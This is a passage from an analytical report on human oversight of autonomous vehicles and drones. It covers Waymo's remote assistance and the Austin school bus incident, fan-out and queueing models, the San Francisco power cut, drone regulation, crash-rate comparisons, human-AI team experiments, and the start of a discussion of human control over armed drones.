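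Markey's staff are more concerned about connection quality. They cite research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and note that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. They also argue that the companies concede that a good connection matters, because several design their cars to pull over when they lose it. The companies would answer that a car able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself needs the connection to finish its trip but not to stay safe. Aurora says that if no specialist replies, its truck should still be able to pull safely off the freeway.

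Whether that answer is good enough depends on where the vehicle stops. A robotaxi at the kerb can wait several minutes for advice, but one that blocks an ambulance or stops in a live traffic lane needs help quickly. In those cases, the time it takes to reach a free and competent agent matters far more than a tenth of a second of network delay. Medians are also the wrong figures for judging rare emergencies. May Mobility's worst case is at least three and a half times its typical delay, and Waymo's published figures include no worst case.

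### How often people help

Markey asked how often the vehicles request help from remote staff and in what share of sessions the human input changes the driving plan. All seven companies declined to give figures. Waymo said it tracks requests by city and time of day but considers the numbers trade secrets that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. May Mobility argued that companies measure sessions differently, so a comparison could mislead.

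In 2022, about 90 per cent of Motional's remote sessions helped a car past an unusual stationary obstacle. That share fell to about 6 per cent after the company improved its software's lane changes and other avoidance manoeuvres. This suggests that the software now handles these obstacles better, but the total number of sessions is unknown, so the figures don't show whether people now help more or less often.

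As the companies argue, a count of requests is hard to interpret. Cautious software may request help it doesn't need, while overconfident software requests too little. Waymo says its rate of requests per mile has fallen, which could mean that the cars have become more capable or that they request help less readily. The proportion of sessions in which a person changed the car's plan is easier to interpret. If it is high, the safety of the service depends partly on how often those people are wrong.

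Even very reliable agents would make many mistakes at this scale. In February, Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week. If each ride led to one question and agents answered 99.9 per cent correctly, they would still give about 400 wrong answers a week. The question and accuracy rates are invented, because the real ones are secret. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and is working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

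### The school bus in Austin

One case in which a remote worker gave a driverless car a wrong answer is public. Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the folding signs that tell other drivers to stop, were extended. An empty Waymo car was approaching from the opposite direction in daylight and clear weather. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) draws on video evidence for its account.

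The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo software sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver went by in the lane next to the Waymo car. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove on past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and none crashed.

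Markey's staff cite the case in their report, where they also warn about Waymo's use of staff overseas. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where the company requires a local driving licence but not a US one. Those agents may well know less about American roads, and US authorities would find it harder to question them after a crash. But the agent in this case was in Michigan, so the case doesn't support the worry about overseas staff. A slow connection, which the staff also suggest, is an unlikely explanation because another vehicle had time to pass between the question and the answer, and the signals were still active when the car moved off. Nor can one error by one American agent show that agents abroad are just as good. Waymo would have to publish error rates for each centre to show that.

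The form of the question may have contributed to the error. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off, and the software could not distinguish the two. Asking two separate questions might have made the agent look for the stop arms, and requiring a second person to confirm any "No" about a school bus might have caught the error. The agent may also have misread the video or pressed the wrong button.

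The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause and has published only a preliminary account of the incident, dated 3 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028, and notes that the agency's recommendations will not be binding. Waymo had issued a software recall over passing school buses before the incident, and NHTSA is now reviewing whether the fix was adequate, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

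### Can the car reject bad advice?

All seven companies assured Markey that their software would not follow dangerous advice. Zoox went furthest, writing that its robotaxi would ignore guidance that conflicts with reality, including guidance based on outdated video. Waymo made a narrower claim. It said that its automated driving system can reject suggestions and is designed to refuse unsafe paths, and that engineers check this before every software release.

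The assurance is most believable when an agent proposes a path. If a cyclist rides into the path, the sensors can detect the cyclist and the car can wait. A factual answer is harder to check, because the software requests one when its sensors haven't settled the question. In Austin, the car's lane past the bus was presumably clear, so a check for obstacles would have found no reason to stay put. The danger was that a child might step out from behind the bus. The software had some evidence against the agent's "No", since it had stopped for the bus, but it evidently gave the agent's answer more weight.

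In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) quotes the industry's claim that the car's computer rejects bad advice and replies, "Apparently not for school buses". Koopman also describes an earlier case, from January 2024, in which a Waymo car ran a red light after a remote operator gave it a wrong command. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, apparently in reaction to the car, but no injuries were reported. For Koopman, what matters is whether a remote person's decision can cause harm, regardless of whether that person has a steering wheel.

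Waymo has described an agent's advice as just one input to the software. Koopman objects in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that an accelerator pedal has also been just one input to a computer for decades, and the person pressing it is still driving. The comparison works well for the answer in Austin, which seems to have decided whether the car moved, but less well for a path that the software checks and may reject.

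Koopman also suggests that a robotaxi arguably drops to Level 2 for the few tens of seconds it waits for help. Level 2 seems a poor fit. A Level 2 driver supervises continually and can brake at any moment, while a Waymo agent answers a question and moves on to another car, so the agent has, if anything, less chance to notice a mistake and correct it.

Remote agents' bad answers rarely seem to lead to serious crashes. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. That figure includes any such crashes caused by its agents' mistakes, but it would not include the Austin incident, because the car hit nobody. In 2025 Waymo had outside auditors examine its remote assistance programme. They reviewed training, daily practice, and whether the work counted as assistance or driving.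 Waymo doesn't mention any test of how the cars respond to false answers.

The company could count how many of its agents' wrong answers the cars rejected and how many they followed, because it logs every exchange between an agent and a car, and its supervisors already review samples for mistakes. It has not published either number.

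## How many machines can one person oversee?

Because Waymo's remote agents move from car to car, a small staff can support a large fleet. On 17 February 2026, according to Waymo, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Drone companies also have a reason to share staff, because taking the pilot out of the aircraft saves little money if each drone still needs its own pilot on the ground. Researchers who study teams of robots have been trying since the early 2000s to calculate how many machines one person can handle.

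### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate at once. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related it to how long a robot keeps working and how long a person has to spend on it. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, explain the reasoning using neglect time, which is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long a person takes, on average, to put the robot back on course.

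Suppose a drone needs 20 seconds of attention and can then fly for 120 seconds without any. In each cycle of 140 seconds, the operator is busy with that drone for 20 seconds and free for 120, which is long enough to help six more drones for 20 seconds each. With the first drone, that makes seven:

number of machines = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 120 / 20 + 1 = 7

An operator with seven drones has no spare time at all. The formula works only if each drone needs help at the exact moment the operator becomes free, and if the operator always turns to the right one. Nehme and Cummings point out that this cannot hold in practice. People solve complex problems one at a time, so drones that need help together have to wait. Mary "Missy" Cummings and her colleagues therefore added waiting time to the interaction time. If each interaction involves 10 seconds of waiting, the result falls from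 seven drones to five:

number of machines = 120 / (20 + 10) + 1 = 5

A drone may wait because the operator is helping another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) describes a simulation in which the second cause accounted for more of the waiting. Including waiting times cut the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Even when the drones were so automated that operators only handled exceptions, unnoticed problems cut the number by 36 per cent.

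*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) also separates two things that neglect time combines: what a robot can do and what its operator believes it can do. If the drone in the example can fly unattended for 120 seconds but its operator trusts it for only 60, the operator will check it too often, and the formula gives four drones. An operator who trusts it for too long will leave it waiting for help. In the paper's experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle.

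### Experiments with several drones

Recent experiments suggest that an experienced pilot can keep good track of about five drones, and can operate more but with a weaker grasp of what each is doing. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked six experienced pilots to supervise simulated drones inspecting buildings in a city centre. The pilots wore headsets that showed a three-dimensional miniature of the site. The drones flew themselves, but the pilots had to relaunch them after charging, reroute them and sometimes fly one by hand when it lost satellite positioning.

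Each pilot flew seven-minute missions with 5, 10 and 15 drones, in varying order. The researchers paused each mission three times, hid the display and asked the pilot questions such as how many drones had stopped and why. They had estimated from earlier trials that each drone would need help about every 263 seconds, for about 25 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 10.6. The load in the table is the fleet size divided by 10.6.

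| Drones | Predicted load on the pilot | Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | Points inspected per drone | Points inspected in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47% | 0.86 | 39.6 | 198 |
| 10 | 94% | 0.63 | 38.2 | 382 |
| 15 | 142% | 0.61 | 32.1 | 482 |

The pilots' awareness of drone status fell most between 5 and 10 drones, although the formula still predicted that they could keep up. Productivity per drone barely changed over the same range, so a company that measured only completed inspections would not have noticed the drop. With 15 drones, the pilots intervened less and left more to the software. One pilot called 5 drones comfortable and 10 "pushing it", and would fly 15 only in a simulator.

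Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise 5 to 10 drones while maintaining situation awareness. Ten seems too high given the awareness scores, although six pilots are too few to determine the limit precisely. The site had only 532 points to inspect and the drones were running out of them, which may be a simpler explanation for the lower output per drone at 15 drones.

The number of drones can also change during a shift, for example when an operator takes over a colleague's fleet. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 people recruited online. They watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 coloured drones flying across a screen. One drone vanished partway through, and they had to name its colour. Adding two drones from one clip to the next made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight or more reduced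 it, and removing eight or more improved it slightly. The participants weren't pilots, and software could easily report a missing drone, so the study measures how well people can watch a swarm and is weak evidence of how well they can command one. The results still suggest that operators should receive extra drones a few at a time.

One person can command far more drones by giving orders to the whole group. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, a 2023 account of US military field exercises, examines whether a single operator can command more than 150 autonomous vehicles. By the later exercises, the team could consistently field large swarms by giving them mission-level objectives. *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for controlling several aircraft, describes this kind of supervision, in which people set the goals and limits, authorise actions and handle exceptions, while the aircraft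 work out their own movements. Sending 150 drones to search a district takes one decision, but if ten of them develop separate faults, the operator has ten problems to deal with and is back in the position of Xu's pilots.

### When requests come together

The fan-out formula uses averages, so an operator with plenty of free time overall can still keep a machine waiting. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one person helping ten robots as they learn tasks such as handling a test tube would be busy between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task. The paper cautions that these averages put no limit on how many robots might need help at once or how long they would wait.

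In the standard textbook model of a queue with one server, requests arrive at random and the average wait is

average wait = time per request × load / (1 − load)

where load is the fraction of time the operator is busy. If each request takes 20 seconds, the average wait is 20 seconds at a load of 50 per cent, but three minutes at 90 per cent. This is one reason that a supervisor whose time is almost fully used can't respond promptly.

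A large pool of staff copes much better with random requests than a small one. Waymo keeps its request rate secret, so this example uses an invented rate and answer time. If each of its 3,000 vehicles sends one request every two hours and an agent takes 30 seconds to answer, the fleet sends 1,500 requests an hour. Answering them takes 12.5 hours of work, so on average 12.5 agents are busy. If the requests are independent, more than 25 agents will rarely be busy at once, and 70 agents seem more than enough.

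But requests often have a common cause. If something multiplies the rate by ten, the fleet needs 125 agents. The 70 on duty can answer 140 requests a minute while 250 arrive, so the queue at first grows by 110 a minute. In a real fleet, this growth slows because a car waiting for an answer doesn't send another request, whereas in the textbook model the queue grows without limit for as long as the surge lasts. With these values, the queue would level off when about 1,320 of the 3,000 cars were standing still, each for about nine minutes.

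Hiring for the peak would leave most agents idle on an ordinary day. With the same invented values, Waymo's planned fleet of 20,000 vehicles would need about 83 agents for its average load and 833 for a tenfold surge. Preventing the requests, or applying one answer to many cars, would be cheaper.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to. But it sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and the car waited at the junction for the reply. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

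Waymo (2026) later gave California regulators a timeline. The first lights failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable problems. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began calling cars back to their depots because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and agents took longer to reply. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

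Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In over 96 per cent of those stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this figure probably refers to stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

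Most of the stops ended without a rescue, but some did harm in the meantime. The Transportation Authority reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and Waymo cars got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, including the one at the substation. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, told a hearing that the city's dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The power cut had therefore overloaded both the people who responded to the cars' requests and those who took the city's calls.

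Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, a centre for research on law and technology, observed that some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is hard if the system treats each car as a separate case. An agent who answers requests in the order they arrive may spend 30 seconds on a car that can't move because the one in front is still waiting for help.

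Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure". Waymo suspended service nearly an hour after the surge, and the lights had started failing five hours earlier. Cummings, who now runs a robotics centre at George Mason University, rejected the idea that nobody could have planned for the outage. "California loses power all the time," she said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

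Waymo's main remedy was to reduce requests. Its staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, and cars there make fewer confirmation checks at junctions with dead traffic lights. One human decision replaces hundreds of separate answers, much as a swarm commander gives a single order to a group. The company also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights, so that staff can act sooner.

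These changes address what went wrong in December. They also remove some of the human checks that Waymo once thought prudent, so their safety depends on the software often being right about dark junctions even when its confidence is low. They would help less in an earthquake that left rubble on the roads, because the cars would need human help with hundreds of different problems. Adding staff or stopping the service early would help in either case. At the city's hearing in March, Waymo declined to say how many remote operators it had for each car or when it would increase its capacity, although it had given worldwide figures for February.

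California has since set a response time for calls from emergency officials, but not for requests from cars. From 1 July 2026, companies must have enough staff to answer officials' calls within 30 seconds, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A required response time is probably better than a required number of staff per car, because it remains meaningful when the fleet grows or the software improves. The new rules also let the Department of Motor Vehicles order a company to reduce its fleet, hours or area, where previously it could only suspend or revoke the permit.

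Companies must also report "immobilizations", and say whether several of their cars were stuck at the same time. The definition covers only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away, so it would leave out over 96 per cent of the long stops during the power cut, including any car that blocked a junction for ten minutes before it got its answer. The state's Public Utilities Commission separately counts stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo normally treats those figures as confidential.

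The power cut came up again when Waymo applied to expand its paid service in California. San Diego's transit agency objected that the cars could block its buses and trolleys. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that staff asked Waymo for its procedures during major disruptions, then approved the expansion on 14 August. The staff ruled that the objection was outside the scope of the decision, partly because the Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for road safety.

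### Civil drones beyond the operator's sight

Drone operators have to avoid other aircraft, sometimes with very little time to react. If a light aeroplane flying at 50 metres per second and a drone flying at 20 metres per second head towards each other, they close a one-kilometre gap in about 14 seconds, less than the 20 seconds the operator in the fan-out example spends on a single drone. A person overseeing several drones can make less urgent decisions, such as whether to cancel a delivery, but the drones have to avoid collisions by themselves, or other aircraft have to keep clear of them.

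Under current US rules for small drones, this question mostly doesn't arise, because one person may not fly, command or act as observer for more than one drone at a time without a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). With limited exceptions, a person must also be able to see the drone, as FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains. ("BVLOS" stands for "beyond visual line of sight".) Companies that want to run a fleet beyond visual line of sight therefore need individual approvals.

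The FAA proposed a general rule for such flights, known as Part 108, on 7 August 2025. The agency missed the 1 February 2026 deadline that an executive order had set for the final version (DroneXL, 2026). It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 10 July. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule was still there on 3 December, four days before a deadline set by Congress. The rule's contents were not public when the agency submitted it (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*), so the final requirements may differ from the proposed ones.

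The proposal shifts responsibility from the individual pilot to the company. An operations supervisor would be responsible for all the company's flights, and flight coordinators would oversee the drones in the air. The company would have to train its staff, keep records, and make sure they were qualified and fit for duty, according to DLA Piper (2025). It would also need approval for the area where it planned to fly, and would normally have to stay below 400 feet (122 metres), according to the law firm Knobbe Martens (2025). Delivery companies with the simpler of two kinds of approval could have up to 100 drones in the air, but that cap alone does not determine how many drones one coordinator may oversee.

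The most disputed part of the proposal would, in some circumstances, require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically to yield to a drone. Ryan lists exceptions for aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, for the airspace around busier airports, and for the most densely populated areas. The rule makes sense for drones, which can easily detect a broadcast signal and steer away from it, but it is harder on the pilot of an old aeroplane without a transmitter, who would have to spot a small drone in time to avoid it. The FAA reopened the proposal for comment on this question in January. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for how crewed and uncrewed aircraft would communicate and avoid each other.

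The European Union has had common rules for flights beyond sight since the end of 2020, and it sorts flights by risk. Low-risk flights need no authorisation, but the drone must generally stay in sight and below 120 metres. For most flights beyond sight, the operator must assess the risks to people on the ground and in the air, and a national authority then authorises the operation. Part 108 is meant to make such case-by-case approval less common in the United States.

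A European standard scenario also covers simpler flights beyond sight, and operators can use it after making a declaration. It limits the drone to one kilometre from the pilot, or two if observers are watching the airspace. The drone must have a geofence, a programmed boundary that its software prevents it from crossing, and a way for the pilot to end the flight if the normal controls fail.

A geofence and a planned response to lost link can keep one drone in trouble from taking up all of its supervisor's attention. In Xu's simulation, while the pilot flew one drone by hand, any other drone that had a problem held its position or flew home. But a failed radio mast could cut off a whole fleet at once, just as the power cut affected hundreds of cars. If every drone is programmed to return to base when it loses its link, they will all arrive together, and the operator, with no link to any of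 them, can't stagger their landings. The company therefore has to set the landing order before the first drone takes off.

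## Does adding a human make these systems safer?

Anyone with the power to intervene in a car's driving will prevent some crashes and cause others, so adding a person makes the car safer only if they prevent more than they cause. In Austin, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and then drove past it because a person gave the wrong answer. Cases like this suggest that if the software drives better than most people, a person who overrules it will usually replace a good decision with a worse one. The usual reply is that people notice things the software misses.

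### Waymo's crash rate

Most of the evidence that software can drive better than people comes from Waymo's cars. The company's latest analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Waymo did the analysis itself and published the underlying data. It compared the crash reports it must file with NHTSA to police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas, leaving out freeways. Some streets are more dangerous than others, so it weighted the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

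| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

The crash counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and its estimates of how many crashes it avoided. The intervals treat Waymo's crashes as random, independent events and the human figures as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. All the figures include crashes that were another driver's fault.

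The first row is the source of a claim that news outlets have repeated since September, that Waymo's cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), for example, mentions it. Waymo made the claim in a blog post on 24 September, which refers readers to its analysis. The figure is based on three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and sets a case aside as "unknown" if the report has not arrived in time. One more confirmed case would lower the reduction to 93 per cent, which would hardly change the conclusion.

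The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has made a more independent comparison. For the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' descriptions of their crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers (confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent). The rate of crashes with nonfatal injuries was 81 per cent lower. The researchers still had to rely on Waymo's own mileage and crash descriptions. No other company publishes enough mileage for such a comparison.

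Both analyses found lower crash rates for Waymo than for human drivers, but they used very different benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's figure includes an estimate of injury crashes not reported to the police, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the gap probably arises because Waymo weighted its benchmark towards busy streets, while Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. Even against the lower benchmark, Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was about three-quarters lower, though its rate for all reportable crashes there was only 35 per cent lower.

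### Empty cars, freeways and remote staff

A robotaxi with nobody inside has fewer people to injure, and about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 28 per cent of driverless crashes across several companies injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of human drivers' crashes. The share was 44 per cent when the driverless car was occupied, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo has a good answer to this objection. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and its crashes in which airbags deployed fell by as much as its injury crashes.

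Deaths are too rare to compare Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. At the human rate in the IIHS data, 50 million miles would produce about one fatal crash, so the absence of any among Waymo's driverless cars is only weak evidence that they are safer. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to report a separate result for deaths.

The figures also exclude freeways. Between 1 October and 9 November 2026, Waymo's cars were involved in 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes, Rivers reports. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision, so they would not have raised the crash rate even if the analysis had covered freeways. The 40-minute delay to the ambulance during the San Francisco power cut would not have raised it either. California now requires companies to report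 whether an immobilised car was blocking an emergency vehicle, according to the California State Assembly, so it should at least be possible to count some of these cases.

Human drivers as a group include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Comparing Waymo's cars with this group is a fair way to estimate what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary driving, but it is weak evidence about whether a sober, trained person should be able to overrule the car.

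The low crash rate reflects the software and its human support together. Remote agents responded to queries from the cars throughout those 271.3 million miles, while other staff decided where the cars could drive and when to withdraw them. The software alone could have a higher or lower crash rate, depending on whether the agents prevented more crashes than they caused.

Federal crash data can't show whether remote human help makes driverless cars safer. Waymo's reports list the operator of a driverless car as "none", although the company uses remote assistance, whereas Cruise's reports listed a remote operator. The form also doesn't distinguish remote driving from advice. Comparing cars with and without safety drivers would be more direct, but the mileage available to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) covered only driverless trips. Even with mileage for both, researchers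 would have to account for companies tending to use safety drivers with new software and in unfamiliar cities, where crashes may be more likely anyway.

### Experiments with people and AI

In the laboratory, researchers can test the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, a comparison the crash data do not allow. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments. To put tasks with different scoring systems on one scale, it expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

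On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

Two tasks from one of the studies illustrate the difference. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both.

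| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the better people are at a task, the better they can judge which of the AI's answers to trust and which to reject. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

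A follow-up by the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 mostly newer papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers made small checks. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results tested the AI alone, so the second figure depends on a small part of the data. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but this finding was exploratory, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

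Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) draw a broad conclusion from the earlier meta-analysis. In *Humanwashing*, they argue that companies and officials use the phrase "human in the loop" to suggest safety without showing what the human achieves. They are right to ask for evidence, and the experiments give no reason to assume that a human reviewer improves a system that already outperforms people.

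But the experiments differ from driving in important ways. In most of them, people chose from a fixed list of options, and an average score usually counts all mistakes of the same kind equally. A supervisor who stops a car needlessly ten times and prevents one death would lower such a score while making the car safer. The experiments also provide little evidence about people who step in only when asked. They provide the clearest evidence against having a person review every decision when the machine makes better decisions than the person.

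### A machine that overrides the pilot

Sometimes it is safer for the machine to overrule the person. Fighter pilots can fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have blacked out in a hard turn, lost their sense of which way is up, or concentrated too long on a target. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which takes control for a few seconds and pulls the aircraft up.

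Auto GCAS continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and climbed hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path is about to come too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre, then returns control to the pilot. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited it with saving at least 11 pilots. One was a student who blacked out over Arizona in 2016. His instructor saw the dive from another aircraft and shouted at him over the radio to recover, but had no control over the student's aircraft. Auto GCAS did have control, and pulled it out of the dive.

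The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would distrust or switch off a system that kept taking the controls. Auto GCAS therefore waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. If the aircraft is still diving by then, the pilot is probably unconscious or unaware of the danger, so an intervention is unlikely to be a nuisance. The pilot can still override it.

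Uber's self-driving car in Tempe and Auto GCAS, which automatically steers aircraft away from the ground, both delayed acting to avoid false alarms. Uber's car waited a fixed one second before braking, even if it needed that second to stop. Auto GCAS waits only while its own manoeuvre can still save the aircraft, but starting this late leaves less room for error if the map or the aircraft's estimated position is wrong.

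### When intervention helps

Human intervention is likely to add safety when the person has information the machine lacks, has time to act on it, and makes mistakes in different situations from the machine. The same conditions apply when the machine intervenes. Auto GCAS meets them because it has the terrain map, reacts almost at once, and doesn't black out as a pilot can.

A remote agent often has useful information, such as a call from the fire service about a closed street, and usually has time to use it if the car has stopped to request guidance. The third condition is less obvious, because two fairly reliable watchers can still fail at the same time.

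Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car's software misses 100 hazards in 10,000 dangerous situations, and a supervisor watching the same road misses 500, or 5 per cent. Either can stop the car, so a hazard leads to a crash only if both miss it. The supervisor also sometimes brakes or swerves unnecessarily, which causes 60 additional crashes.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
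| Hazards the software misses | 100 | 100 |
| Of those, hazards the supervisor also misses | 5 | 50 |
| Crashes the supervisor causes | 60 | 60 |
| Total crashes with the supervisor | 65 | 110 |
| Total crashes without the supervisor | 100 | 100 |

If the errors are independent, the supervisor misses 5 per cent of the 100 hazards that the software misses, the same rate as for any other hazards. In the last column, low sun blinds the cameras and the supervisor at the same moments, so the supervisor misses half of those 100. The supervisor still misses 500 hazards overall, and so is no less attentive, but now makes the car more dangerous.

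Better software can also leave a supervisor causing more crashes than they prevent. If the software missed only 10 hazards instead of 100, a supervisor whose errors were independent of the software's would prevent nine or ten crashes and still cause 60. To be worth having, that supervisor would have to intervene much less often or much more carefully. This is the strongest case against human intervention, and it applies mainly to people who can take control at any moment. An agent who can only tell a stationary car to keep waiting is unlikely to cause many crashes, though the car may block the road.

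Automation bias can also turn independent errors into shared ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups of doctors and AI systems outperformed either alone, because they made different mistakes. The study combined diagnoses that the doctors and AI systems had made separately. A company could do something similar in remote assistance by having an agent describe what is on the video before seeing the software's interpretation.

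The decision to take Waymo's cars off the freeways met all three conditions. Officials and company staff could see a pattern across many cars that no single car could detect, and they had days to respond. They were also unlikely to make the software's mistakes about closed lanes. If they were wrong, the main downside would be slower journeys, though the cars would also drive more on city streets.

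## What does human control mean when a drone can select its own target?

The operator of an armed drone may have only seconds to make a decision, with a poor picture and no radio link, while the people who took Waymo's cars off the freeways had days. A mistake with the drone can kill people. "Human control" of such a weapon can mean approving each strike or deciding hours earlier where the drone will search for targets. Governments have argued in Geneva since 2014 about how much control is enough.

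### Identifying, selecting and engaging

An attack has three steps. Identifying a target means working out what an object is, for example that a shape under some trees is a tank. Selecting it means deciding to attack that tank rather than another one or none at all. Engaging it means using force against it. A person can have a different role in each step.

| Step | Person in the loop | Person on the loop | Person out of the loop |
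|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Studies the video and decides what the object is | Sees the software's label and can correct it | Does not see the label |
| Select | Chooses the target | Sees the software's choice and can veto it | Has set only the type of target and the area |
| Engage | Orders the strike | Can call off the strike before impact | Cannot stop the strike |

An operator who approves every strike but sees only the software's labels takes part in selecting targets but leaves most of the identifying to the software. Weapons have long been able to engage targets automatically. When a pilot fires a heat-seeking missile at an aircraft, the pilot chooses the target and the missile steers itself. Letting software choose the target is newer and more disputed.

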